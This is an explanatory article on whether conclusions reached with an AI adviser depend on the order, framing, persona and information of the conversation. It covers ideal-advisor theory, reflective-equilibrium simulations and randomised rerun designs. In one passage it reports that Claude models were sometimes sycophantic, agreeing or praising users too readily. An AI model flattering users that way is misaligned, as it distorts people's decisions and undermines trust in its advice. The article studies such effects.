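# Testing whether AI-assisted reflection depends on its path: randomised reruns, robustness scores and what stable conclusions show

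## What is a reflection path, and why would an adviser rerun one?

People now take personal decisions to AI chatbots as well as to friends and professionals. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, drew a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automatic classifier picked out about 38,000 of these, or roughly 6%, in which people asked what they themselves should do. Of those, 27% were about health and 26% about work. Relationships and money were noticeably less common.

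An *adviser* here is an AI system that helps a person think through a decision or a question of value. A nurse might ask whether to move to another city, away from a father who is getting frail. The adviser can look up whether the city is short of nurses, but whether she should move depends on how much she cares about pay, the work and living near her family, and she may not have settled that when the conversation starts. So the adviser supplies facts, raises considerations, asks questions and sometimes pushes back, until she forms a view.

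The nurse, Ines, could have two versions of her conversation, with the same facts and arguments in a different order. In the first, the adviser begins with the job offer, which includes better pay and a training post she has wanted for years. By the time her father comes up, she is already picturing the new flat, and she treats his care as a problem to solve, working out who could look in on him and how often the trains run. She decides to accept. In the second, the adviser begins with her father, and she talks about his fall last winter. When the job comes up, she sees it as something that would take her away from him, and she decides to decline.

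The *reflection path* is the ordered series of arguments, questions, facts and replies that a person or a model goes through before reaching a conclusion. The *endpoint* is that conclusion. *Path dependence* means that different paths lead from the same starting point and the same material to different endpoints. The material has to be the same because new information can justify a different conclusion. If only the second adviser had mentioned that the new hospital was about to close the ward, a different decision would be unsurprising and might be a sign of good thinking.

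In real life Ines has only one of these conversations, and she cannot tell from it that the other would have ended differently. An outsider reading the transcript cannot tell either, and Anthropic concedes that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. The obvious remedy is to rerun the same deliberation from the same starting point along a different path and compare the conclusions.

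Ines might reach different conclusions by different paths because she may not have a finished ranking of pay, work and family for the conversation to uncover. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a paper on drawing out people's values through dialogue with a chatbot, argues that people rarely have preferences ready to be extracted and that, in a new situation, they form them as they reflect. The paper also cites research in which prompting people to weigh trade-offs made their stated preferences more stable, so reflection may narrow the spread of endpoints as well as create it. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) add in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that when an unfamiliar case sets people's preferences against each other, they often resolve the conflict inconsistently, depending on their circumstances, the people around them and how the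 issue is presented to them.

Order is only one way a path can affect the result. The older use of "path dependence" concerns technology, and the standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of people's chats with language models, summarises the idea as minor early choices that reinforce themselves until they have major effects. A single conversation can work the same way. Anthropic reports that Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation, so a flattering start makes it harder for the model to change direction later. An opening remark about how exciting the offer sounds could shape every question after it.

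### What a person would want after ideal reflection

This matters because, on an influential view, an endpoint of the right kind settles what is good for a person.

The crudest version, that whatever a person desires is good for them, fails because someone may want a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) describes how philosophers have tried to repair it. They first counted only what the person would desire with full information about the thing and its consequences. But a person may be unable to take in that information, and a description of a life does not convey what living it is like. So they added that the person must understand the information, have experienced the possible lives and reason well from ends to means. This improved self is so unlike the actual person that its desires may no longer suit them.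 If it has learnt the joy of proving theorems, that is hardly a reason for a labourer with no mathematics to take up a hard problem. In 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton responded by treating the improved self as a source of advice. On his view, a person's good is what that person would want their actual self to want, if they looked at their present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning.

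Others had the idea before Railton. A history of these theories co-written by the LessWrong contributor crazy88 traces it to Henry Sidgwick in 1874, and later to John Rawls and John Harsanyi. Norlin (1995) puts the question plainly: "What would my fully informed self, my 'Ideal Advisor,' have me pursue?" The name could mislead here, because an Ideal Advisor is an imagined version of the person, while an AI adviser is a separate system with no special claim to see things as Ines would.

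The view has always had critics. David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued in the 1990s that full information may be impossible, because appreciating a life of close attention to others takes a different sort of person from appreciating a life of cheerful obtuseness. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) argues that versions built on informed preferences are more plausible than the critics maintain. Sobel also considered an "amnesia model", in which the idealised person lives one life, forgets it completely, lives the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. This bears directly on reruns because the forgetting is meant to remove an effect of order, so that no life influences how the person sees the one after it. Sobel doubted that it would work, since a person who recovered all those memories at once might be in no state to judge any of the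 lives.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that the order of reflection might matter even if an idealised self eventually took in every fact, novel and experience. Someone who read a certain novel before learning certain facts could end up with very different values than if they had learned the facts first. Ordinary lives seem to work this way. For example, a person meets a partner who loves the Stoics, and a year later is living in another state and reading Seneca. Carlsmith saw no guarantee that idealised lives would be different.

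On the view Carlsmith was examining, the outcome of ideal reflection *makes* a thing valuable for the person, rather than detecting a value that was already there. If two equally good orders of reflection led to different endpoints, nothing further could settle which was right, so the person would have no single answer. By contrast, if two engineers add up the same loads in different orders and get different totals, one of them has made a mistake, and the bridge will eventually show which. Carlsmith offered different endpoints as a possibility, with no experiment behind it, and allowed that the endpoints might converge.

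This matters to Ines even if she holds no theory of value. Franklin and colleagues list the usual ideal conditions as rational reflection, full information, no pressure and enough time, and a patient adviser with a large store of facts roughly approximates all of them. She may well come away thinking that she has found out what she really wants. If the other order would have led her to a different conclusion, that is worth knowing, even though it would not show that perfect reflection also depends on order, since the half-hour chat may simply have been too short.

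### When two steps do not commute

Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, turn path dependence into a formula. They describe the person just before interaction number *t* by a state, $X_t$, which bundles together whatever matters for the purpose at hand. In their illustration it holds competence, judgement, reliance on AI, motivation or self-monitoring, acquired biases and agency. An interaction turns this state into the next one:

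$$X_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(X_t)$$

The symbol $\mathcal{T}$ stands for whatever the encounter does to the person. In full it carries subscripts for the AI system, the way it delivers its help, the task and setting, and the time that passes. Now take two kinds of encounter, A and B. Path dependence shows up when, for some starting state $X$,

$$\mathcal{T}_B(\mathcal{T}_A(X)) \neq \mathcal{T}_A(\mathcal{T}_B(X))$$

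The step in the inner brackets comes first, so the person goes through A and then B on the left, and B and then A on the right. The formula describes two steps that do not commute, which means that their order makes a difference.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose Ines's inclination to take the job is scored from 0 to 100. She starts at 50 and accepts if she finishes at 50 or above. Talking about the training post (A) multiplies her score by 1.5, and talking about her father (B) subtracts 20 points. If she discusses the job first, she goes from 50 to 75 to 55 and accepts. If she discusses her father first, she goes from 50 to 30 to 45 and declines. The order matters because the effect of A depends on her score at the time. If A instead added a flat 25 points, she would finish at 55 in either order. With the original effects, if Ines needed 60 points to accept, she would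 decline both times despite the ten-point gap, so recording only yes or no can miss a path dependence that a finer measure would catch.

Under the formula, two steps fail to commute if the two orders lead to different results from even one starting state. One clear difference is therefore enough to show that order matters, but finding none for one pair of arguments and one person doesn't rule out a difference for other pairs or people. Language models can give different replies to the same prompt, so a difference between orders may be due to chance. Testers need *exact repeats*, reruns with nothing changed, to measure how much conclusions vary by chance.

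Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues call non-commutativity one empirically testable form of path dependence, but they explicitly do not define path dependence by it. The length of an interaction, the number of repetitions and the manner of delivery can also change where a person ends up, even if the order stays the same. The formula also does not cover lock-in of the QWERTY kind, because if the opening remark decides which questions come up at all, the two conversations no longer contain the same A and B to swap. None of the paper's own four case studies includes a swap, so the formula describes what to test for and is not yet a finding.

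### Reruns as sensitivity analysis

People who build mathematical models have a standard method for a closely related problem. They treat the model as a function that takes inputs and returns an output, then run it many times with randomly drawn inputs and record each output. The spread of the outputs shows how uncertain the result is. The analyst then gives each input a sensitivity index, a number for its contribution to that spread. The analyst can then conclude, to use an example from *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), that one factor alone is responsible for 70% of the variation. *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024) allows the function to be any system that takes inputs and returns an output, including an AI model.

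In Ines's case the output is the endpoint, and the inputs are *factors*, the features of the path that the tester deliberately varies: the order of the arguments, their wording, the adviser's persona (supportive, say, or challenging) and the set of facts supplied. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) separates two questions. The first is how uncertain the prediction is, which here becomes how often Ines ends up accepting. The second is which inputs are responsible, such as the order of the arguments or the adviser's persona. The paper also remarks that running a model "just once" sounds weird to practitioners, though someone who consults an adviser normally goes through the reflection only once.

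Drawing paths at random reaches combinations that nobody thought to try. It also lets a tester use the share of acceptances in the sample to estimate the share across the whole pool of paths, which a few hand-picked paths cannot do. Testers who pick paths by hand usually start from a baseline and change one thing at a time. *sensobol* (2021), which presents a software package for sensitivity analysis, argues that this explores too little of the space and cannot detect interactions between factors. Even a small case with six arguments, two wordings and two personas has 2,880 paths, because the arguments alone can come in 720 orders. Suppose a challenging adviser sways Ines only when her father has come up first. A tester who changes only the persona, and then only the order, will see no effect either time.

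Someone still has to define the pool of paths. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) explains that methods covering the whole input space generally require the analyst to specify a probability distribution over it. For reflection paths, this means deciding which conversations count as plausible and how often each kind should appear. If the paths in the pool are nearly identical, almost any conclusion will look stable.

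### Whose endpoint the rerun records

A rerun may record the adviser's verdict, a simulated user's conclusion, or a real person's conclusion. People easily confuse these, but a result about one is weak evidence about the others.

The adviser's verdict is the easiest to test. The tester writes out Ines's situation, feeds it to the model along many paths and asks each time whether she should take the job. Anthropic has also tested a model's replies, though it measured sycophancy (agreeing or praising too readily), not changes of verdict. Its researchers took real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, gave part of each to a newer model as if it were that model's own earlier exchange, and graded the next reply. The user's half of such a conversation is fixed text, so no user is present whose mind could change.

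An adviser's output can differ greatly from what happens to the person. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed a classroom experiment in which an AI tutor raised school pupils' scores in mathematics practice by 0.361 on a normalised scale. In an exam minutes later, without the AI, those pupils did no detectably better or worse than pupils who had never had it. Mathematics practice is very different from deciding about a frail parent, but the gap is a reason for caution about inferring Ines's endpoint from the adviser's verdict.

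A *simulated user* restores the back-and-forth. A second language model, or a script, plays Ines and answers the adviser, and the tester records what the stand-in concludes. The stand-in can begin each run with no memory of the last, which makes it a practical analogue of Sobel's amnesia model. It may be harder to sway than Ines or far easier, and only a comparison with real people could show which.

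Ines would most like to know about her own endpoint, but she cannot start afresh, because the first conversation would affect the second. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that nobody ever observes both of the states that one person would have reached along two different paths. Researchers can assign many people to paths at random and compare the groups, but that yields an average, which can hide effects on individuals. Suppose hearing about the job first leads half of all people to accept it and the rest to decline, and hearing about the father first reverses each person's decision. Both groups would then accept at the same rate, even though everyone's decision depended on the order.

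## Would perfectly careful reflection still depend on its path?

If Ines's two conversations ended differently only because they were short, more careful reflection would lead them to the same conclusion. Carlsmith thought it might not, but nobody can test this on a person, since nobody reflects perfectly. A computer model comes closer because it can simulate a reasoner that overlooks nothing and never gets tired. Wherever the rules leave a choice open, the program can follow every option to its end.

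Philosophers have built such models of a method called *reflective equilibrium*. A person starts from their own judgements and looks for general principles that would explain them. Some judgements usually clash with the principles, so the person keeps revising one or the other until everything fits. Rawls gave the method its name, and the idea goes back to Nelson Goodman in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as standard practice in moral and political philosophy. The entry adds that, on the mainstream view, a person should use only *considered judgements*, which are those made when distortion is least likely. On that view, Ines should not start from whatever she felt on the night her father fell.

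### How the model works

In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned this description into rules that a computer can run. They represent a topic as a *sentence pool*, a fixed list of sentences and their negations. An agent's *commitments* are the sentences it accepts. The agent can stay silent about a sentence but cannot accept both it and its negation. A *theory* is a set of sentences from the pool that serve as principles. A fixed list of *arguments* determines which sentences follow from which, and a theory's content is everything that follows from its principles. Theories must be consistent with all the arguments, whereas commitments may imply a contradiction, as people's often do.

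Three desiderata determine how good a combination of theory and commitments is. *Account* (A) is high when the commitments match the theory's content. *Systematicity* (S) is high when a few principles have a lot of content. *Faithfulness* (F) is high when the agent has kept the commitments it started with. Each has a maximum of 1, and the overall score Z is their weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

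$$Z = \alpha_A A + \alpha_S S + \alpha_F F$$

$$A = 1-\left(\frac{d_A}{n}\right)^2 \qquad S = 1-\left(\frac{p-1}{c}\right)^2 \qquad F = 1-\left(\frac{d_F}{n}\right)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations, $p$ is the number of principles, and $c$ is the number of sentences in the theory's content. The mismatch $d_A$ grows by 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for every implication on which the agent takes no position. The drift $d_F$ grows by 1 for every starting commitment that the agent has dropped or reversed. New commitments do not reduce faithfulness.

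The agent first holds its commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest score. Then it holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments with the highest score. It repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. If several options tie for best and the current one is not among them, the agent picks one of the tied options at random.

In this model, a person's moral judgements always settle, because no revision lowers the score and the number of possible states is finite. A 2013 LessWrong comment, *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, raised the possibility that they never do. Its other suggestion, that there might be several equilibria depending on the order of the arguments, is harder to dismiss.

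### A worked example

A small example uses four sentences about killing one person to save five:

- $s_1$: A judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages.
- $s_2$: A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- $s_3$: A bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley.
- $s_4$: A person must let five die if saving them requires killing one.

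The agent starts out accepting $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$. In the arguments, $s_4$ implies $s_1$, $s_3$ and the negation of $s_2$. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

When the agent looks for a theory, taking $s_4$ as the only principle scores higher than keeping the three judgements as separate principles, even though $s_4$ contradicts what the agent thinks about diverting the trolley. The three separate principles match its commitments almost perfectly but systematise very little. The agent then revises its commitments to suit the new theory by reversing $s_2$ and accepting $s_4$, which slightly reduces faithfulness but removes the whole mismatch.

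| State | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting commitments, three principles | 0.994 | 0.750 | 1 | 0.909 |
| Starting commitments, $s_4$ as the theory | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| $s_2$ reversed, $s_4$ accepted | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

No further change improves the score, so this is the endpoint. It is also a *full equilibrium*, meaning no other combination of theory and commitments scores higher and the commitments exactly match the theory's content. No step involved a tie, so an agent with this start and these weights will always end up condemning the bystander who diverts the trolley.

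Different weights can change that and leave even a reasoner that makes no mistakes stuck at a worse endpoint than necessary. With weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the agent chooses the three separate principles in the first step. It continues to think that the bystander may divert the trolley, rejects $s_4$, and stops at a score of 0.950. The other endpoint would still score 0.994 under these weights, but the agent can't reach it because it never revises its theory and its commitments in the same step.

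### When two theories tie

Beisbart and colleagues give another example, with seven sentences, in which chance decides the endpoint. The version below keeps their logical structure, with wording invented to fit Ines. She starts with five commitments: training matters more than comfort, she should take the job, she should keep a steady wage, she should look after her father herself, and she should live near her family. The other two sentences in the pool are principles. "My career comes first" implies the commitments about training, the job and the wage, and rules out looking after her father herself. "My family comes first" implies those about the wage, her father and living nearby, and rules out taking the job.

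With weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10, two theories tie at the first step. One combines "my family comes first" with the judgement about training, and the other combines "my career comes first" with the judgement about living nearby. If the random choice selects the family theory, Ines decides against the job. She later drops the judgement about training too, because keeping it as a separate principle loses more in systematicity than it gains in account. If the random choice selects the career theory, she takes the job, decides not to look after her father herself and stops insisting on living nearby.

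Both endpoints are full equilibria with the same score. She has the same starting commitments, arguments and weights in both runs and overlooks nothing, yet she declines in one and accepts in the other.

### How often does this happen?

Simulations from 2023 measured how common such cases are. They used 13,000 randomly generated networks of arguments over seven sentences, each with two random sets of starting commitments, for a total of 26,000 setups. They used the weights from the trolley example, which a search had chosen because they often led to full equilibria. At each tie, the program followed every branch.

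In 13,621 setups (52%), at least one branch reached a full equilibrium, a state with nothing left to improve. Of those setups, 10,440 (77%) had exactly one full equilibrium, and the other 23% had several. This second split concerns path dependence in a single person, since the branches of one setup differ only in how ties were broken. The simulations also included 2,444 pairs of setups in which both starting sets led to exactly one full equilibrium in the same network. Both sets led to the same equilibrium in 648 of these pairs (27%). Each pair represents two people who begin with different convictions, so path dependence need not be the reason they disagree at the end.

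The 77% figure may make the method look better than it is, because it excludes branches that stopped short of a full equilibrium. A setup with one full equilibrium could still have other, inferior endpoints. The figure also doesn't measure how likely each branch is or how far apart the endpoints are.

More importantly for Ines, the model does not present arguments in any order. The agent sees every sentence and argument from the start, and its path can vary only through ties. The 23% therefore arises without any difference in the order of arguments, which is what distinguished her two conversations.

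*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) reintroduces order by having simulated agents consider one case at a time. They compare each case with a rule, which consists of a typical case and a tolerance for departures from it. When an intuition clashes with the rule, an agent can suppress the intuition, change the typical case, change the tolerance or postpone the decision. In groups of ten, agents who shared a starting rule and the same intuitions could still end in different equilibria. Small random differences in how they handled clashes could cause this even when they all took the cases in the same order, and different orders made the divergence larger. The size of the effect may be partly due to the model's design, because an agent can never reopen a case it has decided, and its early decisions constrain all the later ones.

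### Is it a problem if there are several equilibria?

Philosophers had predicted this without simulations. Daniel Bonevac argued in 2004 that reflective equilibrium depends on its path, and McPherson made the same objection in 2015 in *The Methodological Irrelevance of Reflective Equilibrium*. Their objections concern the order in which a person makes revisions and the fact that the method often permits several revisions without choosing among them. McPherson concludes that nothing "even minimally determinate" counts as someone's psychology in equilibrium. This is a particular problem for Rawls, who, on McPherson's reading, used the method primarily to describe people's moral outlooks, leaving aside whether those outlooks are correct. If the objection succeeds, there may be no single outlook to describe.

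The simulations suggest that this conclusion is too strong, at least for small and tidy problems, where most setups that reached a full equilibrium had only one. Defenders of the method can also stop requiring a single equilibrium. Some, including the philosopher Catherine Elgin, are pluralists, who accept that several can each be justified.

The simulations help defend pluralism against the complaint that anything goes. For 30 of the networks, the program tried every possible set of starting commitments. In the median network, 870 starting sets led to full equilibria, but to only 22 different ones. Different paths from the same starting set could lead to different equilibria, but in only 8 of 30,879 cases was every sentence in the pool accepted in some of those equilibria and rejected in others.

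Pluralists can add that an equilibrium is justified relative to the starting commitments, arguments and weights behind it. This explains disagreement between people who differ in one of these, but it doesn't help Ines in the tied example, where all three are the same for both decisions. A pluralist would have to tell her that both decisions are justified, which may be true, but she would still have to choose between them.

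### How far the numbers carry over

Seven sentences are very few compared with the 25 needed to reconstruct one philosophical article on trolley cases. With 25, an agent would have to compare about 850 billion possible sets of commitments ($3^{25}$) at each revision. A larger pool also offers more opportunities for ties, so the share of setups with a single equilibrium might well fall.

However, the model treats all starting commitments as equally strong. Ines is presumably surer of some than of others, so exact ties should be rarer for her than for the simulated agents. But she may have many near-ties, and an adviser's choice of words could settle those, as the random draw settles exact ties in the model.

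Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compared four versions of the model across 576,000 setups and found that its behaviour depended crucially on the weights and the size of the pool. In the two versions that replace the squares in the formulas with plain differences, the best state keeps every starting commitment if faithfulness has more weight than account, but always fits its theory exactly, whatever the agent has to give up, if account has more weight. The runs for 2,765 setups gave no result because they exceeded a limit of 400 branches or 100 steps.

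The 2023 simulations also produced a substantial share of unique equilibria with other weights, so the broad pattern does not depend on a single setting. But the 77% figure is not an estimate for people, and nobody knows which weights would describe Ines.

### A form of debate that does not depend on its starting point

Chung and Duggan (2019), in *A Formal Theory of Democratic Deliberation*, prove that under certain assumptions a debate ends at the same position wherever it starts. They compare debate with two other modes of deliberation. In all three, arguments can replace the current position with another.

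Their example is a couple choosing a car. From best to worst, the cars rank luxury sedan, minivan, sports car on fuel economy; minivan, sports car, sedan on cost; and sports car, sedan, minivan on performance. In *myopic discussion*, an argument based on any criterion can replace the current choice with a car that ranks higher on that criterion, regardless of what came before. Fuel economy can move the couple from the sports car to the minivan and then to the sedan, cost can move them back to the sports car, and the cycle can repeat for ever.

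*Constructive discussion* adds a rule. Once an argument has supported a car, it can only bring in a car that ranks even higher on that argument. The discussion must then end, but the outcome depends on the path. Suppose the couple start with the sports car and use each argument to bring in the car that ranks highest on it. The last argument they use then determines which car they buy. They buy the minivan if they consider fuel economy, performance and then cost, but the sedan if they reverse the order.

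*Debate* keeps this rule and has two speakers with opposite preferences take turns choosing the arguments. The wife likes the sports car best and the minivan least, and the husband the reverse. She opens by proposing the minivan because it is cheap, which uses up his best argument before he can save it for the end. He does the same to her by proposing the sports car for its performance. The only argument left is fuel economy, which favours the sedan, so they buy the sedan, the second choice of both. They would buy it whichever car they had started from.

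The general result is similar. With an odd number of arguments, the debate ends at a compromise position that comes first in at least one argument's ranking. For each speaker, fewer than half of the arguments have a top-ranked position that the speaker would prefer to this compromise.

The proof needs a finite set of positions and a fixed list of arguments, each of which ranks all the positions without ties. The speakers must have exactly opposed preferences, remember every move and play perfectly. Under these conditions, the starting position never affects the outcome, but who speaks first sometimes does. With an even number of arguments, two positions can qualify as the compromise, and the outcome is the one the first speaker prefers.

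An adviser could stage such a debate for Ines, with one voice for the job and one for staying. Because she has only two options, the theorem reduces to counting. If the number of arguments is odd, the option with more arguments in its favour wins, and an argument about the new flat's balcony counts as much as one about her father's health. Suppose three arguments favour staying and two favour the job. Adding two trivial arguments for the job would reverse the result, and changing the starting position would not reveal this.

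## How is a set of randomised reflection paths designed?

As with Ines's debate, reruns can show that a conclusion depends on something only if the tester varies it, so the tester first chooses what to vary. Before seeing any results, the tester also has to decide which of those changes ought not to change the conclusion.

In a second invented case, Owen is 51 and earns well as a structural engineer. His mother has dementia and can no longer safely live alone. He could leave his job to look after her, or keep it and pay for carers. The tester can vary the order of the arguments Owen hears, their framing, the adviser's persona and the information he is given. Each of these can sometimes change his mind for a good reason.

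### Invariance and responsiveness

*Invariance* means that the endpoint stays the same when something irrelevant to the question changes, and *responsiveness* means that it moves when something relevant changes. Both ideas come to AI from software testing. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a set of tests for language software. A team that had already extensively tested a commercial product for judging whether text is positive or negative used CheckList and found new bugs in it. As *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains, CheckList's invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, and its directional expectation test makes one that should shift the answer in a particular way. In a restaurant review, for example, swapping the name of the city would suit the first test, and adding "I was ill for two days" would suit the second.

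A tester who checks only invariance can give a perfect score to a useless adviser. If an adviser answers every dilemma with "it depends what matters most to you", no reordering will change its conclusion. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about generic, template-like answers, which would count as perfectly invariant while showing no sensitivity to the case.

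Their own experiment shows how much work it takes to make a stable result informative. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, with and without irrelevant material such as an emotional story or an unrelated earlier chat. This added noise had to leave the moral structure of the case intact but be plausibly strong enough to affect the answer, because stability under weak noise would show little. The lists often changed in length, but their content stayed similar. To check whether the similarity measure was too coarse to detect a difference, the researchers also ran a far smaller model. In several conditions, its lists for the same case with and without noise were about as similar as lists for unrelated cases, which showed that the measure could detect a failure.

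An adviser can also respond too strongly to a new detail. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that people keep their judgement when a detail adds nothing to a settled case, such as a family tie that does not override a professional duty, whereas language models often give the same detail high priority. A large change in an adviser's answer is therefore not proof of good judgement. The tester needs a reason to expect a given fact to change the answer in a particular direction.

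### Order

To test order, the tester changes the sequence of the arguments and keeps their wording, number and source the same. Some phrases can distort the test, because "finally" fits only the last argument and "most importantly" adds emphasis wherever it appears. Some arguments also depend on others, and the tester should move these together as a block. For example, a reply to Owen's worry about his pension makes no sense before the worry itself.

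Even with clean text, an argument's position can affect how important people think it is. *Inferring the importance of arguments* (Igou and Bless, 2003) reports three studies in which listeners expected the most important arguments at a particular point in a message, and arguments placed there had the most influence. The effect disappeared when the experimenters made that expectation less applicable. *Judgments and decisions based on attempts to disambiguate the given information* (Igou) discusses one of these studies, in which participants heard one argument for a position and one against. The later argument had more influence when a single communicator gave both, but not when two communicators gave one each. If the effect were due only to hearing the argument more recently, it would presumably have appeared in both conditions. A later experiment, reported in *Conversational expectations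 as a basis for order effects in persuasion* (2007), found that order influenced attitudes through the importance people attached to the arguments.

Suppose Owen's adviser ends with his mother's fear of having strangers in the house, and Owen concludes that the adviser considers this the most important point. If the adviser did put it last for that reason, the order is a form of advice, and it is sensible for Owen to give it some weight. In a test, however, a random draw sets the order, so it reflects nobody's judgement, and Owen has no way of knowing this.

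The tester can separate the two explanations by telling users in some runs that the order is random. If the order effect disappears in those runs, it probably arose because users inferred emphasis from the order. If it persists, it has another cause, perhaps an early commitment that influences what follows. Most runs should still omit the notice, since ordinary conversations with an adviser don't include one.

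### Framing

Framing is harder to vary without also changing the information given, because two sentences can state the same fact and still tell a listener different things. The standard requirement, *description invariance*, is that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) describe two senses of "equivalent" that Sher and McKenzie distinguished in 2006. Two descriptions are *logically equivalent* if each must be true whenever the other is. They are *information equivalent* if a listener would learn the same information relevant to the choice from either one. "Half full" and "half empty" are logically equivalent for a measuring cup with water up to the middle. But speakers are more likely to call the cup half empty if it was previously full, so the phrase is evidence about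 what happened earlier.

Sher and McKenzie call this *information leakage*. A doctor who says that 85% of patients survive a treatment, rather than the equally true "15% die", gives some evidence that survival is high compared with other treatments. The choice of words can also reveal the speaker's attitude. In an older experiment, participants who played research supervisors gave a bigger budget to a team with "30 successful projects out of 50" than to one with "20 unsuccessful projects out of 50". Sher and McKenzie reversed the task by describing a strong or a weak team and asking people to report its record to a manager. People were more likely to mention successes when the team was strong. The supervisors who gave more money to a positively described team were therefore following a cue that tends to be right.

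*How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,593 participants. Some read that girls do just as well as boys at maths, and others read that boys do just as well as girls. Sentences like these imply that the group named last is the standard. Participants who were better at spotting such implications were also more likely to judge that group naturally better at maths, and the link held for groups without a maths stereotype, such as Montanans and Wyomingites. A framing effect can therefore be stronger in people who understand the wording better, so a more capable simulated user will not necessarily be less affected by it.

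A tester might tell Owen that, among people at his mother's stage who have a relative at home full time, 80 in 100 are still living at home a year later, or that 20 in 100 are not (the figures are invented). The two versions must otherwise match in numbers, detail and tone. Giving the corresponding figure for people with paid carers in both versions also helps, because Owen can't then infer from the wording whether 80 is unusually high, though he may still infer what the adviser favours.

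Leakage does not explain every framing effect. In the best-known experiment, people choose between saving 200 of 600 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. They tend to take the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble when they are described as deaths. As McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has established that the wording leaks information in this case. Both options are framed the same way, so it is unclear why readers would take the wording as a sign that one is better. Owen's two versions are more likely to leak information, because they describe only the option of leaving work.

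A changed choice also need not be an error if the person's preferences are incomplete, which fits Owen's situation closely. McKenzie and colleagues point out that description invariance assumes complete preferences, meaning that the person has a definite ranking for every pair of options. In one of their examples, somebody weights one attribute of an option between two and three times as heavily as another, with no more precise weight in mind. Suppose Owen weights time with his mother against his working life in this way. Leaving scores 5 for time and 5 for work, and a compromise with shorter hours scores 4 and 7.5. With a weight of two, leaving gets 15 points and the compromise 15.5. With a weight of three, leaving gets 20 and the compromise 19.5. His values do not determine which option is better, so a framing that shifts the weight within its range can change his choice without making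 either choice wrong.

Their other example is a student, described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who was torn between leaving the country to fight the Nazis and staying at home to support his mother. He accepted both duties but had no principle for deciding between them. Different framings may emphasise different duties, so if Owen's conclusion changes with the framing, that doesn't show he reasoned badly in either run. It is still useful for him to know that the wording could have decided his answer, because he may have assumed that his values did.

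Testers also need several wordings of each framing. *FramingQA* (2026) tested open models on questions from fields such as law, medicine and finance, and found that a model could have a moderate average score but near-zero consistency, even between different phrasings of the same framing. With only one gain wording and one loss wording, a tester can't tell whether a difference in answers comes from the gain or loss framing or from the particular sentences used.

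### Persona

The tester changes the adviser's manner here but keeps the substance of its arguments. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) offers a practical way to do this. It splits an instruction into a task and an opening phrase meant to exert influence, so that the same phrase can precede many tasks without changing their content. The released collection has 400 such phrases. A persona for Owen's adviser could work similarly, with fixed remarks placed between arguments whose wording stays the same.

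Those remarks can easily turn into evidence. "Take your time, this is a hard one" is mostly manner, but "I think you'd be very good at this" is a judgement about Owen's abilities. If the persona is a retired dementia nurse, everything it adds comes across as professional testimony, and Owen would be reasonable to move towards it if the nurse were real. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) sensibly distinguish between a source's verified track record, which may legitimately affect how far people trust it, and a source label that an experimenter assigns for the test, which carries no such record. Such labels can still have an effect. Models in their study rated the same answer about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to themselves rather than to another model.

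A change that a study treats as a cue can also add a relevant fact. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) rewrote 2,939 personal conflicts from an online forum in several ways while keeping the core conflict the same. Some rewrites added a single sentence meant to shift blame, such as the narrator's admission that "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way." That sentence gives information about the narrator's past, and a careful human judge might well blame the narrator more after reading it, so a changed verdict is poor evidence of fragility.

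A challenging persona can also change the material indirectly. If the adviser asks Owen what he would say to a friend who thought he was making a mistake, he may come up with a consideration that never arises in the supportive runs. The tester can restrict both personas to remarks that ask nothing of Owen, or allow questions and keep the transcripts to see what he came up with. The restricted version is somewhat less realistic, because real advisers ask questions.

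### Information set

The tester expects the information set, unlike the other factors, to affect the endpoint. Owen might or might not read accounts by three people who gave up work to care for a parent. If they describe broken nights they had not foreseen and a long struggle to find another job, he has learnt something about one of his options and should be free to change his mind. An adviser whose endpoint never changes in response to such facts has failed the test, however stable it looks.

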